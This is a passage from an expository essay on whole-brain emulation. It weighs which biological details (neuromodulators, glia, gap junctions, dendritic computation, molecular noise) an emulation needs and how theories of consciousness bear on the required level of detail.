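Matching firing rates does not help much here, because some synapses change with the order of spikes, usually growing stronger when the sending neuron fires first. Suppose neurons A and B each fire five times a second, but A always fires 5 milliseconds before B in the brain and 5 milliseconds after B in the model. The firing rates match, but the connection from A to B strengthens in the brain and weakens in the model. Any such error grows, because the changed connection affects later activity.

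The point-neuron version of the Blue Brain circuit did worst on the kinds of activity that learning based on spike timing depends on. It had fewer precisely timed patterns, and its correlations faded over shorter distances. Such a learning rule would therefore get different input from the simplified circuit than from the detailed one, even where their average firing rates agree.

In dendrites, NMDA receptors respond to the local voltage, so two neighbouring synapses can strengthen each other without making the whole cell fire. A learning rule that depends only on the cell's spikes would miss this. A modeller could add a formula for it to a network of point neurons, but would first have to decide which synapses count as neighbours, which would restore some of the detail that the point neuron removed.

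The direct test would be to put a detailed model and a simplified one through the same experience and compare them afterwards. One obstacle is that the simulations run slowly. At the speed of the 2006 cortex model on Blue Gene, simulating one hour of learning would take 250 days. Newer machines are far faster, but learning also happens over days and weeks, and researchers would have to repeat the test for each kind of experience and each level of detail.

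## What a spiking-network copy leaves out

The models in these tests contain neurons, synapses and little else. Brains also contain cells that are not neurons, chemicals that drift between cells, and genes that switch on and off. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed thirteen such possible complications and informally estimated how likely an emulation is to need each one and how hard it would be to include.

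The list does not specify which factors a modeller could add to a network of point neurons as an extra variable. Others may require a finer level of emulation because they act on a part that a point neuron lacks, such as one branch of a dendrite.

Level 4 models can at least partly account for two of the complications that Sandberg and Bostrom rated "very likely". The first is that synapses briefly change strength with use, which these models already represent with one to three extra variables per synapse. The second is that brains probably contain ion channels that nobody has identified. At least 143 genes code for voltage-gated channels, and cells combine and modify the resulting proteins into perhaps ten times as many variants. A point neuron fitted to a cell's recorded firing includes the effect of unknown channels, but the fit could fail if a drug or something else blocked one of them.

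### Chemicals that change how neurons respond

A neuromodulator, such as dopamine or serotonin, is a chemical signal that changes how neurons respond instead of directly passing on a spike. Neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids, often work this way too. Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. They thought modelling all the modulators' interactions was "probably crucial" because these chemicals affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness.

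A modulator can change what a circuit does without changing its wiring. Take the earlier neuron that rests at −70 millivolts, with a threshold of −55 and a time constant of 10 milliseconds. An input that takes it towards −60 never makes it fire. If a modulator lowers the threshold to −61, the same input makes it fire about 43 times a second. A modeller can represent this with a concentration M for each region:

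τ_M dM/dt = −M + s(t)

threshold = θ_0 − kM

Here s(t) is the rate of release, θ_0 is the normal threshold, and k is the neuron's sensitivity to the modulator. This adds one variable per region and one parameter per neuron, so the model stays at level 4.

The best evidence that such signals shape a whole nervous system comes from the worm, where Randi and colleagues found signals travelling outside the wiring diagram. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the worm's genes code for more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them. A 2023 survey matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs out of roughly 45,000 possible. Some peptides activate several receptors, and some receptors respond to several peptides. The peptides' effects last from seconds to hours. As of 2025, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

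Sandberg and Bostrom rated undiscovered modulators "very likely" to matter but only a "minor" problem to include, since they should resemble the known ones. They used the human genome to estimate how many remained. The genome codes for about 800 receptors of the main type that neuromodulators act on, and about half of these serve the senses. In 2003, 150 to 200 of the others had no known chemical partner, and laboratories were matching 7 or 8 a year. At that rate, they would match the rest in about twenty years and find around 50 more transmitters. But counting receptors can miss some signals, such as the protons that help control the worm's defecation rhythm through a mechanism that relies on a transporter protein in the cell membrane.

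The programming is "minor", since a modeller could easily add 200 concentrations to a network of point neurons, but the modeller would have data to set only a few of them. The roadmap itself calls building quantitative models of these interactions "a sizeable challenge". Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have reliable fluorescent sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides.

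### Signals that drift between cells

Some chemicals travel through the fluid between cells and act on neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation was "somewhat likely" to need this process, called volume transmission. The space between cells is about 20 nanometres wide on average, but it makes up about a fifth of the brain's volume. Nitric oxide, a small molecule that passes through membranes, can reach 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres from its source. Sandberg and Bostrom call it nitrous oxide, which is a different gas. Simulations suggest that neurons can detect a single release of dopamine up to 20 micrometres away, and that the dopamine has a half-life of about 100 milliseconds.

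The concentration C of such a chemical follows

∂C/∂t = D∇²C − kC + S

where D measures how fast it spreads, k how fast it disappears, and S how much the cells release. The typical time to drift a distance x is x²/6D. If D is 300 square micrometres per second, a molecule takes about 0.2 seconds to drift 20 micrometres and about 22 seconds to drift 200. A chemical that halves every 100 milliseconds would vanish long before it had gone 200 micrometres, so how far a signal reaches depends on how quickly the brain removes it.

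Sandberg and Bostrom also cite a 2007 experiment by Harvey and Svoboda, in which strengthening one synapse made others within about 10 micrometres easier to strengthen for about ten minutes. The roadmap suggests that nitric oxide might be responsible. However, Harvey, Svoboda and colleagues reported in 2008 that the effect depends on Ras, a protein that spreads inside the dendrite. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the layout of a dendrite matters than that chemicals outside the cell do.

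Simulating volume transmission requires knowing where each neuron is, but not a finer model of each neuron. An ordinary level 4 model contains only a list of connections, so the modeller would have to give the neurons positions and divide the brain into a grid. With cubes 100 micrometres wide, a human brain of 1.4 litres needs 1.4 × 10^9 of them, and storing the concentration of one substance at four bytes per cube takes about 6 gigabytes. With 10-micrometre cubes, it takes 5.6 terabytes. Two hundred substances on the finer grid would take about 1,100 terabytes, roughly a seventh of the roadmap's storage estimate for level 4.

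### Electrical links and electrical fields

Gap junctions are channels that join two neurons directly, so that current flows from one into the other. They have no row in the roadmap's table. In a point-neuron model, a gap junction adds one term to the voltage equation of each cell:

τ du_i/dt = −(u_i − u_rest) + R I_i + c(u_j − u_i)

Here c is the strength of the link compared with the neuron's own leak. Suppose c is 1 and both neurons have the resting voltage and threshold given above. An input that would take a lone neuron to −50 millivolts makes it fire. If only one neuron of the linked pair receives this input, current leaks into its partner, its voltage levels off at about −56.7 millivolts, and neither neuron fires. The linked neurons fire only if both receive the input, because then no current flows between them.

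Modelling gap junctions needs no finer level of emulation, but the modeller has to add the voltage pulse of each spike separately. In an integrate-and-fire model, a spike is only the instant at which the voltage resets, while in a real neuron it is a brief, large rise in voltage that also passes through the junction.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a detailed 2024 model by Zhao and colleagues of 136 of the worm's neurons, attached to a simulated body. Removing the neurons' branches, synapses or gap junctions disrupted the model's overall activity and impaired its forward movement. This shows that the connections matter in the model, but removing them from real worms would be stronger evidence that they matter in the animal.

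Two groups showed in 1999 that gap junctions are common between inhibitory neurons in the cortex, but Sandberg and Bostrom later thought them relatively rare in mammals, apart from a few areas such as the retina. Gap junctions are also hard to see because the gap between the two cells is about 2 nanometres, and the 2007 workshop recommended a scan with a resolution of 5 nanometres at best. Zanichelli and colleagues say that even maps of the worm often miss some gap junctions, and suggest making a map at a resolution high enough to show them reliably.

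Neurons can also affect each other through electric fields, without any junction. When a neuron is active, current flows through the fluid around it and slightly changes the voltage across its neighbours' membranes. Sandberg and Bostrom rated these ephaptic effects only "possible", because in most of the brain the fluid and the insulation around axons limit them to short distances. In 2011, Anastassiou and colleagues applied weak fields to slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the voltage at the cell body by less than half a millivolt but still strongly influenced when neurons fired, especially if the fields varied slowly, at fewer than eight cycles a second.

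To include fields, the modeller divides the tissue into cubes small enough that the field inside each is almost uniform. The roadmap takes 100 micrometres as the distance over which electrical effects in the cortex fade, and makes the cubes a tenth as wide. A 1.4-litre brain then needs 1.4 × 10^12 cubes. (Another passage in the roadmap gives 1.4 × 10^18 for cubes of the same size, but this is a slip, as its own formula shows.) Each cube needs two vectors that change over time and six numbers that describe how well the tissue conducts in different directions. At one byte for each of these eight items, the total is about 11 terabytes, which the roadmap rounds to 10.

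That is slightly too low, because each vector has three components. Twelve numbers per cube take up about 17 terabytes at one byte each, or about 67 at four bytes each. Either is less than one percent of the roadmap's 10,000 terabytes for level 5. Processing is more demanding, because each cube contains about 700 of the 10^15 neuron compartments, and the program has to add up their currents to find the field. This probably explains why the roadmap expects the fields to need about as much processing as the neurons.

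Electric fields affect the choice of level. Current that enters a cell at one place must leave it at another, and the field depends on the distance between the two places. A point neuron has no such distance, so it produces no field. To include the field, a modeller has to use at least two compartments per neuron or a formula that estimates it from the cells' spikes and synaptic currents.

### Glial cells

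Glia insulate axons, which speeds up their signals, and control the chemistry around synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom also cite experiments in which waves of calcium spread through networks of glia, and in which glia released transmitters that excited or inhibited nearby neurons. They rated it "possible" that an emulation would need to include glia, and rated the problems of implementing them "minor". The waves take seconds or more, so a model would not have to update glia as often as neurons.

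In 2019, Mu, Ahrens and colleagues linked glia to the decision to give up in larval zebrafish. They put the fish in a virtual environment where swimming got them nowhere, and the fish tried harder for a while before giving up. During the failed attempts, calcium built up in radial astrocytes, a type of glial cell. Interfering with these cells made the fish less likely to give up, and activating them made the fish stop swimming.

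A model without glia could miss this behaviour entirely, but a model with them doesn't need fine detail. For this purpose, the glia act roughly like a counter that rises with each failure, drains over time and stops the fish once the count passes a threshold. A model could represent this with one slow variable for a group of cells, but that may not be enough if single glial cells handle different signals in different branches.

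The "minor" rating is harder to defend for storage. Sandberg and Bostrom say that detailed glial processing would raise storage demands at least tenfold, which would take level 4 from 8,000 terabytes to at least 80,000. Memory is now one of the main hardware limits. The tenfold figure may be too high if it relies on the old belief that the brain has ten glia for each neuron, since later counts found roughly equal numbers.

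### Genes, new branches and new cells

Long-lasting changes in synapses require neurons to switch genes on and off, which takes minutes to hours. Gene activity also drives the daily cycle of sleep and waking. The roadmap's table has no row for gene expression, though the text says that nobody knows whether a model without it could reproduce every form of plasticity.

The computing resources needed depend on what the model must track. If the effect on a neuron is only to make its synapses easier or harder to change for a few hours, one variable per neuron is enough. If it depends on individual genes, the modeller might need 20,000 activity levels for each of 10^11 neurons. At four bytes each, that is 8,000 terabytes, the same as the memory for all of level 4. Updating them once a minute would take about 3 × 10^13 updates a second, a tiny fraction of the roadmap's 10^18 operations a second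 for level 4. The roadmap's level 7 needs far more resources because it tracks proteins in every compartment at every time step.

Proteins would be harder to summarise. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that up to about 35,000 types of protein are directly involved in signalling. Many also change their behaviour when enzymes attach phosphate groups to them. A protein with ten sites where phosphate can attach has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, so a model that kept a separate concentration for every state could grow too large to run.

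The brain's structure changes too. Synaptic spines, the small bulbs on dendrites that receive many synapses, can appear or disappear within hours or days, although most last for months. Dendrite branches grow and shrink over months, and a few regions produce new neurons over a week or more. The roadmap rates it "somewhat likely" that an emulation would need to include these changes. It suggests modellers could probably ignore new neurons if the emulation only has to work for a few days and need not form long-term memories.

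A level 4 model can add or delete connections, but it needs a rule for which neurons may connect, because an axon cannot form a synapse with a cell it never touches. Two worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections, but they share most of the pattern of which neurons touch. A modeller could therefore use the scan that provides the connectome to list which neurons touch, then let connections appear and disappear only between pairs on that list.

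### The spinal cord and the body

The human spinal cord contains about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every 10,000 in the brain, and it also learns. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that its circuits for standing and stepping are very flexible, so a scan of the brain alone would lose some of a person's learned control of their body. They thought an emulation was "likely" to need the cord but rated the problem "minor", because including the cord would add little to the scan or the simulation. An emulation with a generic cord might need the equivalent of months of rehabilitation, during which its simulated body would be almost paralysed.

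The blood carries hormones, nutrients and perhaps immune signals to the brain, and the roadmap rates this chemical environment "somewhat likely" to be needed for emulation. The body uses about 2,000 to 2,500 small compounds, and most of their levels take seconds or longer to change. If the model treats the blood as well mixed, it can store 2,500 concentrations in 10 kilobytes. If it also had to include interactions between proteins, it would need to represent about 650,000 interactions. Adding this chemistry doesn't change how finely the neurons must be modelled.

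People disagree about how closely this chemistry has to match the original person's. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* includes hormones and some non-neuronal cells among the requirements for any viable emulation, though it notes that there is no official list. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a dispute over personal identity. One side argues that a copy needs the chemistry of the original body because temperament depends on it. The other replies that memories and lasting traits are in the brain, while hormones mostly cause passing moods. People remain recognisably the same through large hormonal changes, which suggests that a generic body would be enough for most purposes. But a copy permanently given the wrong baseline chemistry might still feel and choose differently from the original.

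### Branches that compute

Neighbouring synapses on a dendrite can amplify each other, so dendrites can do more than carry signals to the cell body. Sandberg and Bostrom think this may not be reducible to a point-cell model. Their table has no row for it, but it is the main factor separating level 4 from level 5.

A small example shows why. A neuron has two branches, with synapses A1 and A2 on one and B1 and B2 on the other. It fires if both synapses on the same branch are active, and stays silent if one synapse on each branch is active. Suppose a point neuron with threshold θ could do the same. The strengths of its synapses, all positive, would have to satisfy

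A1 + A2 ≥ θ and B1 + B2 ≥ θ

A1 + B1 < θ and A2 + B2 < θ

Adding the two conditions in the first line shows that the four strengths total at least 2θ, but adding the two in the second shows that they total less than 2θ. No choice of strengths can satisfy both.

Real dendrites can depart even further from a simple sum. In 2020, Gidon and colleagues recorded from dendrites in slices of human cortex and found electrical spikes that were largest when the input just reached threshold and shrank as the input grew stronger. In their model, a single neuron with such dendrites could respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a neuron that simply sums its inputs cannot do.

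Even so, an emulation may not need thousands of compartments. In the example with four synapses, the modeller only has to record which branch each synapse is on and apply a rule to each branch before adding up the results. Labelling the branches would take one extra byte per synapse, adding 1,000 terabytes to the 8,000 of level 4. The resulting model is coarser than the full voltage equations of level 5 and resembles the artificial network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to copy a pyramidal cell.

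The number of compartments depends mainly on shape. Along an unbranched dendrite, a steady voltage fades as

V(x) = V_0 exp(−x/λ)

where λ is typically 2 to 5 millimetres according to the roadmap. A compartment one twentieth of that length loses only about 5 percent of the voltage from end to end, so a few long compartments would do. But dendrites and the ends of axons branch so often that a faithful division needs pieces of 10 micrometres or less. If branch labels and simple rules reproduce the effects that matter, most of those pieces are unnecessary. Whether they do is uncertain, especially for learning, where synapses may depend on the local voltage and chemistry.

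### A handful of molecules

Concentration models, at levels 6 and 7, work poorly inside a synaptic spine, which might hold only a tenth of a femtolitre. At an average concentration of 100 nanomolar, a spine that size contains about six molecules of a given kind. That number would typically vary by about 40 percent from one moment to the next, so the actual concentration is rarely 100 nanomolar.

One idea about memory is that a synapse stores its strength in a set of proteins that acts as a switch with two stable states. An ordinary concentration model has no randomness, so once the switch is on, it stays on until a new signal arrives. In a real spine, the switch can flip by chance. Suppose that each switched-on synapse has a 1 percent chance of switching off each day. After 100 days, about 37 percent would have stayed on throughout. The concentration model would predict 100 percent, even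 though it contains much more chemistry than a level 4 model.

The modeller can repair this without tracking every molecule, by keeping whole-number counts of molecules and letting reactions happen at random with the right probabilities. It takes less computation to replace the chemistry with a single on-off variable that flips at the measured rate, which gives a level 4 synapse with a little randomness. This simpler model works if the rate depends only on things the model tracks. If the rate also depends on where proteins sit in the spine, or on whether they have joined into larger complexes, the modeller may need parts of levels 8 or 9.

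Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that real synapses are reliable partly because their proteins form complexes or because membranes hold the proteins in place. They think a model might need only the statistics of the complexes, though nobody has shown that this is enough for the synapses that hold long-term memories.

The roadmap rated it "very unlikely" that an emulation needs truly random numbers rather than numbers from an ordinary random-number program. It would need them only if the brain's noise carried hidden information.

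It rated analogue hardware as equally unlikely to be needed. A digital number only has to be finer than the noise, which answers some people's objection that digital numbers cannot match the brain's continuous quantities. If noise hides voltage differences below 10 microvolts over a range of 100 millivolts, 14 bits are enough to represent the 10,000 distinguishable values.

Sandberg and Bostrom also thought it very unlikely that a copy would need quantum computation or the brain's exact activity at the moment of the scan. Losing that activity would probably erase the person's most recent memories.

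### Measuring everything in a small animal

Most of these ratings are not much more certain now. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the functional importance of gap junctions, specific proteins, glia and neuromodulators "remains poorly understood", which makes it hard to decide what data to collect. Their hardware estimates leave out neuromodulation, glia and long-term plasticity, so the emulations they describe would not form new memories.

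One proposed answer is the "detail-first" strategy of measuring activity, wiring and molecules together in small animals. The worm is the obvious place to start because it may be the only animal for which extremely detailed models are currently possible. Even so, imaging one worm at 10 nanometres produces 4 to 12 terabytes of data for each type of label. Separate labels for about 160 neuropeptide genes and 150 receptors would produce roughly 1 to 4 petabytes.

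A map of molecules does not show what each one does. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes finding out either by predicting the molecules' behaviour with AlphaFold-style computer models or by using light to disturb particular proteins while imaging several others in living cells.

With a sufficiently complete model, researchers could remove one factor at a time and see which removals make its predictions worse. The removals in Zhao and colleagues' worm model are a small example. But removing one factor at a time can mislead if two of them do the same job. If glia and a neuropeptide can each stop an animal from swimming, removing only one will make no difference, and a modeller who wrongly concludes that neither matters will leave out both. Ten factors form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, so researchers would have to choose which to test.

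Researchers would also have to decide whether to refit the model after removing each factor. If they don't, a factor can look essential only because the other parameters were tuned with it in place. Refitting avoids this problem, but the remaining parameters may compensate for the missing factor until an animal gets a drug or learns something new. Refitting is the safer choice if researchers then test the reduced model under new conditions.

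Findings from the worm may not apply to people. Many of its neurons pass on graded signals instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on signals outside synapses. A neuropeptide that is essential in the worm might matter less in a mammal, which has faster and more specialised wiring. Conversely, we can learn little from an animal with 300 neurons about how dendrites and spines store decades of memories.

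| Factor | Estimate in 2008 | Evidence now | Level implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term synaptic change | Very likely | Well established and common in models | 4 |
| Unknown ion channels | Very likely | Many possible variants; a fitted neuron can include their usual effects | 4 for familiar conditions, 5 for drugs that act on them |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | Very likely | Strong in the worm; few sensors for most of these chemicals | 4, plus concentrations |
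| Gap junctions | Not rated | Common between inhibitory cortical neurons; often missing from maps | 4, plus a second kind of connection |
| Volume transmission | Somewhat likely | Good evidence that it occurs; its importance for behaviour is less clear | 4, plus positions and a grid |
| Glial cells | Possible | They control when zebrafish give up swimming | 4, plus slow variables |
| Electrical fields | Possible | They shift spike timing in slices of rat cortex | At least two compartments per neuron, or a formula for the field |
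| Gene expression | Not rated | Long-term plasticity requires it; no test of whether a summary is enough | 4 with a slow variable, or 7 within each neuron |
| Remodelling and new neurons | Somewhat likely | Spines change within days; new neurons appear in few regions | 4, plus a list of touching neurons |
| Spinal cord | Likely | Its circuits learn | Same level as the brain |
| Body chemistry | Somewhat likely | Hormones affect mood; their role in identity is disputed | No finer level |
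| Computation in dendrites | Not rated | Strong in slices and detailed models | 5, or 4 with branch labels |
| Molecular noise in spines | Not rated | Expected from the small numbers of molecules; its effect on memory is uncertain | 4 with random switches, or 6 with random counts |

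## Which level each theory of consciousness points to

A copy could include every factor in that table and behave just as the original person would, yet still have no experience. It might be too coarse, if experience depends on some detail that the model lumps together or leaves out. Or it might have enough detail but be the wrong kind of physical thing, if experience depends on something that brains have and computers lack.

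Adding detail can fix an emulation that is too coarse, but not one that is the wrong kind of physical system. For example, electric fields between neurons shift the timing of spikes, so the neurons in a model without them may fire at the wrong moments. Calculating the field in each small cube of tissue would correct this. But if experience needs the field itself, the calculation doesn't help, because however small the cubes are, it only stores numbers about the field in the computer's memory and doesn't create a field like the brain's.

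The philosopher John Searle argued that a simulated brain produces no consciousness, just as a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) reply that a simulated calculator really does add. Wetness depends on water, which the simulation leaves out, while addition depends only on the steps of the calculation, which the simulation keeps. Searle's comparison can't show that a simulated brain lacks consciousness unless we know that consciousness is more like wetness than addition.

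Theories of consciousness disagree about how detailed an emulation must be to be conscious. Scientists developed most of them to explain why some brain activity is conscious and some is not, so applying them to an emulation takes some interpretation.

### Theories about how the brain organises information

According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete for access to a workspace with limited capacity, and the information that gets in is broadcast to the other processes. The theory identifies this broadcast with conscious access.

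This account does not mention neurons. A model made of a few hundred modules could have both the competition and the broadcast, so level 2 of the roadmap might be enough, or level 3 if the competition depends on groups of cells. But criterion 6b requires the same kind of experience the original brain would have had. A level 2 model uses wiring that everyone shares, so even if its workspace made it conscious, it would not broadcast any particular person's memories. On this theory, the detail a copy needs probably depends more on how the brain stores memories than on what makes it conscious.

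Critics object that the theory explains only access consciousness and leaves open why a broadcast should feel like anything. Supporters reply that having information available throughout the brain is central to what people mean by conscious experience. Anyone who accepts the criticism can't use the theory to choose a level for criterion 6b.

Higher-order theories also concern organisation. On these theories, seeing a red apple is a conscious state only if the brain also represents itself as seeing a red apple. An emulation would need both representations, but the theories don't require these to consist of spikes or molecules. The usual objection is that a conscious higher-order state would need a further state above it, and so on without end, while it is hard to see how an unconscious one could make another state conscious.

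Recurrent processing theory holds that when someone looks at an object, they do not experience anything while signals first sweep forward through the visual areas of the cortex. Experience arises when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. A model of cell populations could include this feedback, so level 3 might be enough, or level 4 if the timing of spikes matters.

Chandaria and colleagues point out that global workspace and recurrent processing theories can each be read in two ways. On a computational reading, only the pattern of information processing matters, so a program with the right feedback would qualify. On a physical reading, the parts of the machine must physically act on one another, as neurons in connected areas do. In an ordinary computer, the processor reads a value for one simulated neuron, calculates, and writes a value for another, so the circuits that store the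 two values do not act on each other directly.

Whether a perfect copy on an ordinary computer would be conscious depends on which of these readings is correct. The experiments that led to the theories do not settle this, because in brains the information processing and the physical feedback always occur together.

### Theories about closed levels

Information closure theory, which Chang and colleagues proposed in 2020, ties consciousness to informational closure, the same property that makes a level safe to emulate. According to the theory, a process is conscious if it is non-trivially closed with respect to its environment at some coarse scale. Knowing the state of the environment doesn't improve predictions of such a process's next state, because the process already contains the relevant information about the environment. The theory might explain why people experience faces and sounds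 rather than the firing of their own neurons.

The theory therefore points to whichever level is closed in this way. If experience belongs to that level, a copy can safely leave out what lies beneath it, and evidence that the level is closed would help show that modelling it is enough to reproduce both behaviour and experience.

Two problems make this less useful than it sounds. First, a system can have many closed levels, as the box with the running total does. Requiring that a process carry information about its environment rules out some of them, such as a part that consists of pure noise, but it need not leave exactly one. Second, a waking brain is not strictly closed with respect to its environment. An unexpected sound changes what the brain does next in a way that could not have been predicted from its previous state. Closure would have to be a matter of degree, and the theory would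 then need a threshold or a scale.

The theory appears to allow consciousness in an ordinary computer. A running program can form a closed level of its own, as the software analogy of Rosas and colleagues suggests. An emulation with senses could also carry information about its environment.

### Integrated information and the machine underneath

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) implies nearly the opposite. Tononi starts from the observation that each experience is specific and forms a whole, then looks for physical systems with matching properties.

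Theorists start with a set of interacting units in a particular state and work out how strongly the set constrains its own immediate past and future. They then divide the set into parts in every allowed way and find the division that changes these constraints least. The information lost in that division is the set's integrated information, written φ. If the set can be divided into independent parts, as a heap of sand can, φ is zero.

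Many overlapping sets in the same brain can have a positive φ, but IIT's exclusion rule allows only one of them to be conscious. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) says that consciousness requires a definite set of units, "all of them, neither less nor more", and that this is the set with the highest φ. The same rule applies to grain, which is how finely the system is divided. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) allows the units of a brain to be regions, groups of neurons, single neurons, molecules or even quarks, and the time between updates to range from minutes to microseconds. The grain of consciousness is whichever one gives the highest φ for the whole. The units can therefore be large and slow, but if neurons give the highest φ, overlapping sets of finer parts are excluded (*Only what exists can cause* (2022) gives a small worked case).

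IIT thus implies a definite level, but nobody can yet say which one. Even at the grain of single neurons, the worm's 302 neurons form about 8 × 10^90 sets. A full search would have to evaluate all of them, then do the same at every other grain. A human brain has hundreds of millions of times as many neurons.

According to integrated information theory, an emulation's hardware matters more than its level of detail. In *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, Tononi and Koch (2014) consider a computer that simulates the biophysics of every relevant synapse, axon and neuron in a human brain. They argue that the simulation would not be conscious, just as a simulated star does not bend the space around the machine. The computer is a physical object, so it has a φ. But each of its logic circuits connects to only a few others, and they suspect that it would form many tiny systems with low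 φ, each lasting about one tick of its clock.

Chandaria and colleagues report a small example from Findlay and colleagues, who support IIT. A network of four units that all influence one another scored 391.25 on the theory's measure Φ, which adds up the φ values of the structure that a system specifies. A computer of 117 units that always gave the same outputs as the network scored less than 6. Chandaria and colleagues say that the computer ran a different algorithm, which would make it a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, while Kanai and Ma, whose own theory comes up below, describe the two as fully functionally equivalent. This disagreement doesn't affect the result under IIT, because Φ depends on the physical circuit and not the program.

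Extending the result from 117 units to a supercomputer is a conjecture, though a reasonable one for machines that move data between memory and processor. If it holds, moving an emulation from level 4 to level 10 would make no difference to consciousness, because the same hardware would be running a longer program.

IIT does not require living tissue for consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its causal structure were very similar to that of a natural brain. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls IIT a strong form of "anti-functionalism", while Chandaria and colleagues class it as functionalist in a broad sense. Both descriptions are fair, since consciousness in IIT depends on how a system is wired but not on what it is made of.

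On this theory, a conscious copy would need a chip whose physical parts affect one another as the brain's do at the highest-scoring grain. Even if the chip had one physical part for each neuron, and these parts scored exactly as the brain's neurons do, an overlapping set of smaller components on the chip might score higher. The exclusion rule would then make that set conscious, and the copy of the brain would have no experience.

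### Metabolism, chemistry and fields

Several theorists think consciousness depends on what living things do or on how their cells work. Stronger and weaker versions of these views imply different things for an emulation.

The brain has to keep heart rate, blood sugar and much else within safe limits, and does so partly by predicting them. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who co-wrote the 2026 framework, thinks feelings are how we experience these predictions. If he is right, an emulation would need a body to regulate, and perhaps the chemistry of level 6. In the weaker version of his view, experience depends on how this self-regulation is organised, and only living systems can achieve that organisation. In the stronger version, experience depends on metabolism itself, so a computer could not have it however well it modelled the body.

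A level 6 model tracks the concentration of glucose, but it doesn't burn any. If the simulated glucose runs out, the simulated neurons stop, but the chip keeps running on mains electricity. A critic can reply that the simulated body is at risk inside the simulation, which is where the emulated person lives. The dispute is over whether the risk has to be physical, and a more detailed model of metabolism wouldn't settle it.

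The philosopher Ned Block's "meat hypothesis" is that consciousness depends on the mechanisms that carry out the roles of brain states, as well as on the roles themselves. He does not say which mechanism matters, but Chandaria and colleagues discuss his main candidate, electrochemical signalling, in which a neuron releases chemicals into the fluid between cells that open channels in other neurons. The particular ions would not matter. As evidence, Block cites comb jellies, which may have been the first animals to branch off from the rest. In at least one stage of their lives, signalling within their nervous system is entirely electrical, with chemical synapses only where it meets the outside world. Electrochemical nervous systems have led to animals that are strong candidates for consciousness, but purely electrical ones have not.

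This is weak evidence for a claim about consciousness, because it comes from very few lineages, which differ in many other ways. Chemical signalling may only have made it easier to evolve a complex brain. In that case, the complexity could be what matters for consciousness, and an emulation could share it.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith emphasises the large-scale rhythms of living brains. Waves of ions in the fluid around neurons help coordinate activity across wide areas, and he suggests that they may help unify consciousness. A model of these waves would need level 5 detail and would have to include the fluid between the cells. But if the physical wave itself unifies experience, a list of its values at each moment would not have the same effect.

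Theories based on electromagnetic fields most explicitly tie consciousness to a physical property of the brain. Johnjoe McFadden proposes that when many neurons fire together, their fields combine into one pattern, and that consciousness is the information integrated in that pattern. An emulation can simulate the field's influence on the neurons, but engineers design ordinary chips to suppress stray fields. On McFadden's theory, the emulation might therefore reproduce every spike at the right time and still not be conscious.

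The biochemist Nick Lane looks for the origin of feeling in single cells. The voltage across a cell's membrane can reach 150 millivolts over 5 nanometres, a field of 30 million volts per metre. When a cell runs short of energy, the field changes and thousands of proteins change shape at once. A model of level 8 or 9 could describe these changes, but on the strong reading of Lane's account, the computer itself would have to undergo something similar to feel anything.

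Milinkovic and Aru argue that the brain's scales are inseparable, and they apply the same argument to consciousness. In their view, a machine that isn't carbon-based would qualify as conscious if it computed in the same mixed, energy-limited way as the brain across all its scales, but an ordinary digital computer does not.

Aru, Suzuki and Larkum proposed in 2020 that conscious processing depends on how the upper and lower branches of large cortical neurons work together, so an emulation would need to model these neurons with at least two compartments each. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff tie each moment of experience to the collapse of quantum states in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. Their theory points to level 11 and rules out conscious emulation on ordinary computers.

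### Ordering the theories by grain

Chandaria and colleagues published their framework in September 2026 to show where such theories disagree. They set aside the question of why there is any experience at all and assume only that a discoverable rule links a system's organisation to its experience. They then ask how finely one must describe a system before its experience is fixed. Their five descriptions run from coarse to fine:

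- **Behaviour:** which outputs follow from which inputs.
- **Computation:** the algorithm that produces the outputs. Global workspace, higher-order and recurrent processing theories belong here on their computational readings.
- **Intrinsic causal structure:** how the physical parts constrain one another. IIT belongs here, along with the physical readings of the workspace and recurrent theories.
- **Organism:** how the system maintains and regulates itself, as in Seth's theory.
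- **Organism and environment:** how perception and action link a body to its surroundings.

Each theory has a "critical level", the coarsest description that still keeps what matters for consciousness. Under that theory, two systems that match at the critical level have the same experience even if they differ in finer ways, while systems that match only at a coarser level may have different experiences.

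Chandaria and colleagues treat substrate requirements as limits on which mechanisms can fill a role already contained in one of the five descriptions, rather than as a sixth level. McFadden, for example, accepts that the brain's parts must be causally integrated, and adds that electromagnetic fields must do the integrating. If the limit is direct, the mechanism itself is part of what makes a system conscious, so no other mechanism will do. If it is indirect, only the role matters, and an engineer could use a different mechanism that filled it, though only one is known so far. This distinction separates the two versions of Seth's view quite well, although Chandaria and colleagues admit that the stronger version does not fit neatly, because it leaves no clear line between role and mechanism.

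The five descriptions differ from the roadmap's eleven levels because, as Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge, some of the steps between them widen the boundary of the system instead of adding detail. For example, moving from causal structure to organism adds the heart and the gut, which a model could represent with a few slow variables. If consciousness depends on the organism, then an emulation needs to include a body, but it doesn't follow that it needs to model neurons in finer detail.

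The placement of recurrent processing theory, on its computational reading, is also doubtful. Chandaria and colleagues say that a recurrent network and a one-way network that mimics it run the same algorithm, so this reading should treat them alike. But they also say that on this reading purely one-way networks would remain unconscious. Whether unrolling a loop changes the algorithm depends on how much of a network's internal workings count as part of the algorithm.

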